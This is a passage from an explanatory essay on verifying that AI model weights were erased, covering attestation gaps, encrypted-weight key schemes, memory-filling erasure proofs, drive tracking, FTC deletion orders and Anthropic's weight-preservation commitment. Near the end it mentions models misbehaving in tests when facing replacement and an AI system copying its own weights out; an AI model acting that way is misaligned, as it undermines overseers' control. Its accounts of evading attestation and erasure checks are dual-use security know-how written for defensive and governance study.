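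*On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues, 2020) studies this weakness in tiny devices such as electricity sensors. TOCTOU stands for "time of check, time of use". An attacker can change a sensor's software so that it gives false readings, then restore the original just before a scheduled check so that the sensor passes. The attacker may not need to know the schedule, because malicious software can delete itself when it detects a request for a report.

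One solution is a small piece of hardware that records when the device's program memory last changed and includes that time in the report, so the checker learns how long the current program has been in place. It works on chips with a few kilobytes of memory, but nobody appears to have built an equivalent for a GPU server.

Such a record would help less with weights than with malicious software. It captures changes to program memory, but a program that copies a model only has to read the model. Copying leaves the original unchanged, and an approved program could have made the copy.

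The H100 offers some assurance about what happens after a check. Its hardware prevents changes to the firmware until the next reset, according to Nertney, and a reset destroys the temporary keys that the GPU shares with the customer's driver. A customer whose connection still works can therefore infer that the same firmware is running. This assurance lasts only until the job ends. The operator can then switch the GPU back to ordinary mode, load the same weights from a drive and save another copy. The earlier report would still be accurate, because it covers only the time of the check.

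### The gap in kind

An attestation report identifies the code that should scrub the memory but does not include the result of the scrubbing, so the report looks the same if the code has a flaw.

In 2011, Wei and colleagues tested an SSD that reported a successful erase but had erased nothing. It was presumably running its manufacturer's genuine firmware, so an attestation report would have identified the firmware correctly even though every file was still there. Likewise, Gu and colleagues note that a valid signature on GPU firmware cannot guarantee that it is free of vulnerabilities. Attestation helps a customer reject firmware versions that NVIDIA has withdrawn, but only after someone has found the flaw.

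The GPU's report also omits some of the code involved in scrubbing memory. In confidential mode, the driver in the customer's virtual machine sends the commands that scrub freed memory. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user reported that the check still passed after they loaded a modified driver. The reply explained that the report covers firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, but not the driver itself.

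A driver altered to skip scrubbing should therefore also pass the GPU's check. The CPU's report could reveal the change, but only if it covers the driver files and the checker knows what they should contain. Scrubbing at reset is safer in this respect because the GPU's own firmware does it.

NVIDIA could probably close part of this gap by having the GPU hash its memory immediately after scrubbing and add the hash to the report. Every byte should be zero at that point, so the hash would be the same on every GPU with that amount of memory. A checker would then have evidence that the scrub had worked, but would still depend on the firmware to calculate the hash correctly. The verdict currently has no entry of this kind.

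### The gap in logic

If every device could prove exactly what it held at every moment, a checker could confirm that a particular drive had no copy of the weights. The checker still could not confirm that no copy was left anywhere, because it would have reports only from devices that it knew about and that someone had connected.

The operator with 500 servers could supply 4,000 perfect reports from its GPUs, 500 from its virtual machines and 500 from its drives, but none from the 12 failed drives that left the building earlier. More reports would not help, because a report cannot show that the list of devices is complete. A report that a copy is present and well protected helps even less, since any number of other copies could still exist.

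Checkers cannot get around this by looking for signs of copying, because there are none. *Proving Erasure* (2019) explains that a server has no classical way to prove that it kept no secret backup, since the act of copying ordinary data is undetectable. ("Classical" here means without quantum physics.)

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, contrast an encrypted file with a locked safe. If a borrower returns the safe unopened, the owner knows that the borrower no longer has the contents. But someone who has been given an encrypted file can return or delete one copy and keep an identical one. They show that quantum states, which in general can't be copied, would allow a proof of deletion. That proof doesn't apply to the weights on today's drives and GPUs, because they are stored as ordinary bits.

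*Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes certifying the deletion of ordinary data as impossible in general. A device with limited memory can still provide a weaker guarantee, which the next section covers.

Attestation itself depends on a deletion that nobody outside NVIDIA can confirm. Nertney states that NVIDIA burns a private key into each H100 and destroys all other copies during manufacturing. If another copy survived, its holder could produce signatures identical to the GPU's, and no attestation report would reveal it. There is no evidence that this has happened. Customers rely on NVIDIA's procedures and reputation, much as outsiders rely on a developer that claims to have erased its weights.

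### Encrypting the weights from the start

The best reply is that a developer should not need to find every leftover copy if it stores the weights only in encrypted form and releases the key only to machines that pass attestation. Copies left elsewhere would then be unreadable.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, sets out a design for this. The developer encrypts the model and puts the encrypted files in ordinary storage, while a separate service holds the model's key. When a protected environment starts, it creates a temporary pair of keys and sends the service an attestation report that includes the public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the model's key with that public key and sends back the result, which only that environment can decrypt. The environment then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory.

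NVIDIA recommends a similar arrangement. Its *Architecture Summary* says that any component with access to unencrypted weights must be inside the attested boundary.

In this design, the key service uses attestation to decide whether to trust one environment with one key at that moment. An attestation report is good evidence for this decision because it describes a single environment at a single moment.

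The scheme would also change what someone could get from the leftovers described earlier:

| Leftover | What a finder would get |
|---|---|
| Download cache, snapshot or failed drive | Encrypted weights |
| Page cache on the host machine | Encrypted weights |
| Host memory of the protected virtual machine | Data encrypted with a temporary key that is lost at shutdown |
| GPU memory | Readable weights until something scrubs it or the power goes off |
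| Swap or crash dump from inside the virtual machine | Readable weights, unless the virtual machine encrypts what it writes to its drive |
| Checkpoint saved before encryption began | Readable weights |

This is a large improvement for the operator with 500 servers. The 12 missing drives would contain encrypted files, so losing track of them would matter far less. The operator would have to control a few keys and the environments that had received them, rather than every device that had ever stored the model.

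The reply is right about copies made under the scheme, but it is weak on copies made before the scheme began, on the keys, and on the places where the weights have to be readable.

### Copies from before the scheme

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that training normally takes place outside a trusted execution environment, so unencrypted weights already exist when the scheme begins. Their paper covers only the stage when a model is in use, and they warn that insecure backups may defeat the protection.

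The paper offers two ways to deal with this. The developer can secure its training servers as well as possible and destroy the unencrypted weights once it has encrypted them. That brings back the original problem, because the developer has to find every checkpoint, cache and backup from the training run. A thief needs only one unencrypted checkpoint.

The rule for a single drive, that encryption has to come before storage, therefore applies to the whole company.

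The other option is to train inside a trusted execution environment, so that unencrypted weights never exist outside one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest this for models that need the top two of RAND's five security levels, where even the developer might have no direct access to its own weights. Training this way would close most of the gap, but their paper leaves the design to others.

Slower performance may discourage developers from using confidential mode. Yin and Wang found that it reduced a B300 server's throughput when running language models by 13% to 27%, although software changes recovered much of the loss. They did not measure training. A large training run uses thousands of GPUs in many servers, and their study did not cover the networks that connect servers.

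### Copies of the key

Copies of the keys can remain too. A 256-bit key fits in 64 typed characters, so an employee could write it on paper, and it is too small to be detected by network monitoring that would detect a terabyte leaving the building. A thief would also need the encrypted weights, but the design lets the developer keep those in less secure storage. Someone who already has an old drive can keep it for years, hoping that the key leaks or the encryption fails.

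Where the developer keeps the key determines who could misuse it:

- **The cloud provider's key service** is the most convenient choice. But an attacker who took over the developer's administrator account could find the encrypted weights, change the rule on who may decrypt them and read the model.
- **A key service on the developer's own machine** removes the cloud provider's control over that rule. The developer then has to build the service securely and check attestation reports correctly, both of which are difficult.
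- **A key service inside the trusted execution environment** creates the key there and never lets it leave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's top two levels as requiring this in effect, though it is hard to build on some current systems.

If a developer withdraws a software environment because of a security flaw but forgets to remove it from the approved list, an attacker can start the old version, which will pass attestation and receive the key, and then exploit the flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call such attacks potentially devastating.

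They also advise against using one key for too many copies of a model, because a leak of that key would expose them all. But separate keys make disposal harder. If 500 copies each had their own key, someone would have to delete 500 keys and record each deletion, whereas destroying a single shared key could make all the copies unreadable at once.

Attestation cannot rule out leftover copies of a key, for the same reason it cannot rule out leftover copies of the weights. But keys are much easier to control, because a good key service never exports them from its storage in readable form. The service can also log each time it lets an environment decrypt the model. This log is nearly a full list of where readable weights have been since the scheme began, which few developers could otherwise assemble.

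### Weights in use

The GPU has to work on readable weights. Jain and colleagues note that the weights are unencrypted in GPU memory even in the confidential modes of Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, so protecting them still depends on access controls while the model runs and on scrubbing afterward. Wang and Oswald survey published attacks on trusted execution environments, including physical attacks that measure a chip's power use or cause faults in it.

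Software inside the environment can also write readable weights outside it, by accident or on purpose. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists dangers that the company's design does not prevent, including vulnerable code in the protected virtual machine, a compromised administrator of the key service, and a malicious system image from the model provider.

The danger of a malicious image matters most to an outside inspector who wants to check the developer. The scheme mainly protects the developer's weights from the cloud company and from thieves, but the developer normally writes the software, sets the rules for releasing keys and had the weights before anyone encrypted them.

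An inspector could examine the source code and confirm that the running program matches it. This would detect a malicious image but not a copy made before the scheme began. A developer could already have saved an unencrypted checkpoint to a drive and put the drive in a cupboard, and every later attestation report would still be accurate.

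## Can an outsider check that weights were erased?

An outsider can check that a particular device holds only data they chose, if they know how much it can store. No existing method lets them check that a developer has erased every copy of a model.

### Filling the memory

In 2010 Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure*, described a way to clear malicious software from cheap sensors that lack the hardware for attestation. The checker doesn't search for unwanted data, but fills the device with other data so that nothing else fits:

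1. The checker generates as many random bits as the device can store and sends them.
2. The device writes them over its entire memory.
3. The device reads the bits back and returns them, and the checker compares them with the originals.

Random data can't be compressed, so if a checker fills a device's memory with it and the device returns every bit correctly, the device had no room for anything else. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) defines erasure as successful if, at some moment during the test, the device's entire writable memory is identical to a string that the checker holds. The device can reload its old data a moment later if another copy exists elsewhere.

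Sending everything back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik also designed a version in which the device returns only a checksum of the random data. The device could calculate an ordinary checksum as the data arrived, without storing the data. The checker therefore uses a checksum that requires a key and sends the key last, so the device can't start the calculation until it has stored everything else.

Another shortcut is to check randomly chosen blocks. If 1% of a sensor's blocks hold something other than the random data, and the checker asks for 512 blocks, the chance of finding at least one bad block is

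1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵¹² ≈ 99.4%

(Perito and Tsudik print 99.94%, apparently by mistake.) They tested their method on a wireless sensor with 644 KB of memory. Sending the random data took about 59 seconds, and the fastest checksum took another 28. Other researchers later tested similar methods on small devices, but *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* notes that nobody had compared the methods in the same experimental setting and that the earlier testers had not published their code.

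### What the checker has to assume

The checker must know the device's true capacity. Perito and Tsudik assume that an attacker can change the software but not the hardware, and say software tests of this kind can't work in general against someone who modifies the hardware. An operator who secretly added memory could fill the declared part with random data and keep the weights in the rest.

The device must also work without outside help. Otherwise it could send the random data to a second machine, keep the weights, and fetch the data when the checker asked for it. Perito and Tsudik suggested jamming the sensor's radio to prevent this. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) showed that complete isolation is unnecessary if communication with the second machine is slow enough for the checker to notice the delay. The paper presents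 three protocols and proves them secure under that assumption.

In a data center, the helper could be in the next rack. Cankaya estimates that a server can read its own memory in about 0.1 microseconds and another server's in 1 to 2 microseconds (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026 working draft). Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a checker on the network can detect this difference. Disconnecting the server, or filling every connected machine at the same time, is safer.

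### Testing one server

Suppose a checker wants to fill the memory of eight 80 GB GPUs over a network link that carries 400 gigabits (Gb) per second:

8 × 80 GB = 640 GB

640 GB × 8 bits per byte ÷ 400 Gb per second = 12.8 seconds

If the server secretly kept a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter, the weights would take up 500 GB and leave only 140 GB for random data. The server could then answer about 22% of the checker's questions. The chance that it could answer ten in a row is

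0.22¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000003

or less than one in three million. The size of the model helps the checker here. A list of stolen passwords might take up a few kilobytes, which random checks would almost certainly miss.

The operator can easily defeat a test of the GPUs alone by moving the weights to host memory first, so the checker has to fill that memory too. Filling 2 TB of it over the same link would take another 40 seconds. The operator could also move the weights to the server's 8 TB drive, so the checker has to fill the drive as well. The link could deliver 8 TB in under three minutes, but the drive can't write that fast.

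samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports how long this took in an experiment by the engineering company Amodo Design. The company filled a 1 TB drive with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB per second. After about 12 GB the speed dropped sharply, and the whole job took about 1 hour 35 minutes. At that rate an 8 TB drive would take nearly 13 hours. Data-center drives usually sustain higher speeds, and one that averaged 2 GB per second would need a little over an hour.

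Hidden capacity is a more serious problem than speed. The 8 TB drive in the earlier example, with about 1.1 TB of spare capacity, could return every random byte correctly and still hold a complete 1 TB model. An operator who could alter the firmware might reserve the spare space for the model.

*Security of IoT Device* (2022) concludes that reading every physical block is the most reliable way to check that flash memory was erased, but that the time and cost are "enormous". It recommends a quicker check that runs inside the drive's controller. An outsider would then have to trust the controller, and a proof of erasure is meant to avoid the need for that trust.

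### Adapting the test to AI data centers

Most recent work on wiping AI hardware is about checking compliance with rules or international agreements rather than disposal. An inspector checking a data center for undeclared models could have the operator wipe every machine, so that no hidden model or unfinished training run survives.

Amodo has built part of such a system. At 400 Gb per second, sending enough random data to fill the 500 TB in a large rack would take two to three hours, so Amodo sends only a short seed, from which the machine calculates the data. But a rigged machine could then keep the seed, discard the calculated data and recalculate whatever the checker requested.

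Amodo prevents this with a method from Bursuc and colleagues. The machine calculates the value for each location from the values for several others, called its parents:

value = hash(location number, values of its parents)

To replace a value it has discarded, the machine must recalculate many of the values that led to it. The checker sets a time limit too short for this. In Amodo's test, a server's CPU could calculate 40,900 hashes in the assumed limit of 1 millisecond, and the design made a cheater calculate at least 65,536. This leaves a narrow margin:

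65,536 ÷ 40,900 ≈ 1.6

If an operator secretly had hardware that computed these hashes more than 1.6 times as fast, the guarantee would fail. The checker must therefore know the machine's maximum speed as well as its capacity.

The calculation is also slow, because the machine has to discard values that would be too easy to recalculate. Filling 130 GiB as a single block would have meant computing about 2,000 times as many values as the memory could hold, which would have taken 61 hours. Amodo divided the memory into smaller blocks to reduce the work.

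Amodo wiped more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, and all of an attached SSD. It then measured speeds on a server with NVIDIA H200 GPUs. From these, samdorey estimates that wiping the GPU and host memory of one GB200 compute tray, a newer NVIDIA server, would take 43 minutes. If the wipe included 15 TB of drives, it could take more than 24 hours. Amodo has not yet tested a complete cluster or found a way to wipe the memory in network switches.

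Some memory has to stay unwiped because it holds the operating system and drivers that run the test. Amodo expects this to be less than 1 GiB. One GiB is about 0.05% of a 2 TB copy of a model, but it could hold more than 33 million 32-byte encryption keys. A proof of erasure can therefore show that a model is gone from memory, but it can't rule out that the key to an encrypted copy remains.

Cankaya proposes a wider system for rival governments that don't trust each other's chips. Guards and cameras would monitor who enters a data center and what equipment they touch. Devices called network taps would record fingerprints of all traffic in and out. Memory wiping would be optional. If the operator had to fill the memory of every machine inside the monitored boundary at once, it would have nowhere inside to move the weights, and the taps should reveal any attempt to send them out.

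This would be much stronger than testing one server, but nobody has built the complete system. Cankaya lists leftover flash capacity among the open questions. The test would also miss weights that left the building before monitoring began. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a version of the draft posted on the forum LessWrong, Cankaya accepts that data centers unknown to the inspector are outside its scope.

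A narrower method could help a checker detect outside help. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether data is in a GPU's own memory by timing a calculation that slows down if the data has to come from elsewhere. The method doesn't require trusting the GPU's firmware. They tried the measurements on working GPUs but describe them as heuristic indicators, not proofs, and did not use them to show erasure.

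*ZK-APEX* (2025) applies cryptography to a related problem. Its method lets a device prove, without revealing any weights, that it correctly changed a model to remove the influence of certain data. Each later use of the model must refer to the approved version. The proof covers which weights the system uses, but the paper explicitly excludes physical deletion of the old weights.

### Following the hardware

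An outsider can also follow the drives themselves, relying on witnesses, records and laboratories.

| Method | What it shows | Main cost | How a dishonest developer could keep a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnessed destruction | A particular drive no longer exists | Replacement drives and the witness's time | Copy the weights first, or destroy a decoy with the right label |
| Serial-number inventory from purchase to disposal | Each listed drive is present or has a recorded end | Years of scanning and matching records | Use a drive that was never on the list |
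| Laboratory tests of a sample of retired drives | Few of the drives submitted still hold readable data | Laboratory work on each drive | Withhold the drive with the copy |
| Auditor's report | The company has a procedure and followed it in the cases checked | Fees and staff time | Keep the copy on a system that the auditor doesn't see |

Witnessed destruction gives the strongest evidence about a single drive, because nobody has to trust its firmware. The witness should read the serial number electronically as well as from the label, since someone could move a label to another drive. The pieces left must also be too small for anyone to recover data from them.

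An inventory would have revealed the discrepancy in the earlier example, where the operator bought 512 drives but had certificates for only 500. The inventory is more convincing if the outsider gets the purchase figures from suppliers, because a developer could leave drives out of its own records.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests a similar approach for AI chips. Inspectors would check the locations and owners of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, perhaps using cameras and hard-to-fake identifiers. Sampling suits this purpose because the violations the paper considers involve thousands of chips. But a developer needs only one drive to hide a model, and a pocket-sized drive can hold 4 TB, enough for two copies of a trillion-parameter model at 16 bits.

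For this reason, verification proposals tend to concentrate on computing hardware. The United Nations policy brief *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) contrasts hardware, which is physical and possible to control, with data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists an "asymmetric burden of proof" for negative claims as a challenge. A developer can show that it has a copy of the weights by producing it, but can't show in the same way that it has none.

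### What a sample of drives can show

Suppose a laboratory examines a random sample of a developer's retired drives. If a share p of all the drives still hold weights, and the laboratory examines n of them, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cankaya uses this formula for checking computing records and devices. If 300 sampled drives are clean, the laboratory can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of all the drives hold weights. If the developer retired 10,000 drives, 1% is 100 drives, each of which could contain a complete model. To have a 95% chance of finding a single drive with weights among the 10,000, the laboratory would need to examine 9,500.

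Sampling is much better at revealing careless disposal. Several of the used-drive studies described earlier found data on more than half of the readable drives. At that rate, a sample of five readable drives would have about a 97% chance of including at least one with data on it. Testing a few drives could therefore expose a company that routinely skipped wiping, but would probably miss an employee who kept one drive.

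At an assumed $1,000 per drive, testing 300 drives would cost $300,000, which is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But the developer would have to trust the laboratory, which might recover the weights. The laboratory also needs a way to recognize weights, because an encrypted copy looks like random data and a dishonest developer could claim it came from an overwrite. If the checker chose the overwriting data and gave the laboratory a copy, the laboratory could identify anything else in the drive's ordinary storage.

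### Auditors and employees

Auditors can connect these methods by comparing purchases, repairs and certificates. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that companies can forge financial documents, but says this is probably harder where employees can report wrongdoing safely. It counts 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. With that many people, a company would struggle to keep a large project secret. But copying an existing model takes only one person with the right access, so other employees are less likely to notice.

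Even imperfect checks can deter cheating. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography: a party that wants to avoid exposure will not cheat if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the expected gain. If a hidden copy is worth $100 million and a company has a 5% chance of getting caught, the penalty would have to exceed

$100 million ÷ 0.05 = $2 billion

These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a weak inspection needs a heavy penalty. The rule applies only to deliberate cheating, because a penalty can't make an honest company find a backup it has forgotten.

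### Models that regulators have ordered deleted

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has already ordered companies to delete models. Its best-known case involved Everalbum, the developer of the photo app Ever. According to Haislmaier and Sudentas (2021), the settlement appears to have been the first in which the FTC required a company to delete both improperly obtained data and what it had developed from that data. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* (2021), by the law firm Weil, says earlier FTC orders had let companies keep algorithms developed from such data.

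The FTC's order uses the term "Affected Work Product" for what Everalbum had to delete. Haislmaier and Sudentas quote the full definition, which covers any model or algorithm the company developed even partly from biometric information collected from the app's users. The definition is broad enough to include old checkpoints as well as the finished model.

The FTC gave Everalbum 90 days to delete the models and confirm in a written statement, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The order did not require anyone to examine the company's drives or test its memory, although the FTC could later request records and interview employees. *FTC Requires Company to Delete Proprietary Algorithm as Penalty for Alleged Misuse*, by the law firm Akin Gump, notes that Everalbum owed no damages or civil penalties unless it violated the order.

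A sworn statement that the weights were erased makes someone legally responsible for that claim, and an employee who knows it is false can report it. But the signer may believe every copy is gone when one remains in a snapshot or on a failed drive. The statement is evidence of what the company knows, so its value depends on how well the company has tracked its copies.

Later FTC cases followed the same pattern. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms derived from children's data. In 2023 the FTC required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete facial recognition models and to tell third parties to delete theirs, but the company can't check whether they do.

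These cases show what a regulator accepted from companies whose models had modest value. A government worried that a rival had kept a frontier model would have little reason to accept a sworn statement, since it could not prosecute the person who signed it.

### Keeping weights on purpose

Developers may also have reasons to keep old models. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gives four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from them, some models have misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have morally relevant interests.

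Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, said Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything seen at other AI labs (thezvi, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*). Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on January 5, 2026, and it was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available to paying subscribers afterward, so a retired model's weights can be in use as well as in storage.

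*On model weight preservation* argues that keeping the weights of a sufficiently dangerous model could be reckless, because an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. It argues that in such a case Anthropic should break its promise to preserve them. The company would then have to destroy the preserved copies and any others it had lost track of.

If the developer preserves the weights, an inspector can check particular copies instead of trying to establish whether any copy exists. The developer could declare how many copies it has, where they are and who can decrypt them. The inspector could then visit each location, confirm that the file matches an agreed fingerprint and compare the key service's log with the list of people allowed to use it. Cryptographers already have methods for checking that a server still holds a file. Perito and Tsudik contrast this with the harder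 task of showing that a device holds nothing else.

Accounting for the declared copies would not rule out an undeclared one, but it would make some mistakes easier to find. If a developer declares three encrypted copies in two storage facilities, a readable copy on a retired server is clearly an error or a violation, not part of the archive.

Anthropic could keep its promise by preserving a model's final weights and still erase the temporary copies described earlier, such as download caches, crash dumps and intermediate checkpoints. It calls preservation a small, low-cost first step. But the preserved weights may outlast Anthropic, and the announcement does not say who would take charge of them, or erase them, if the company closed.
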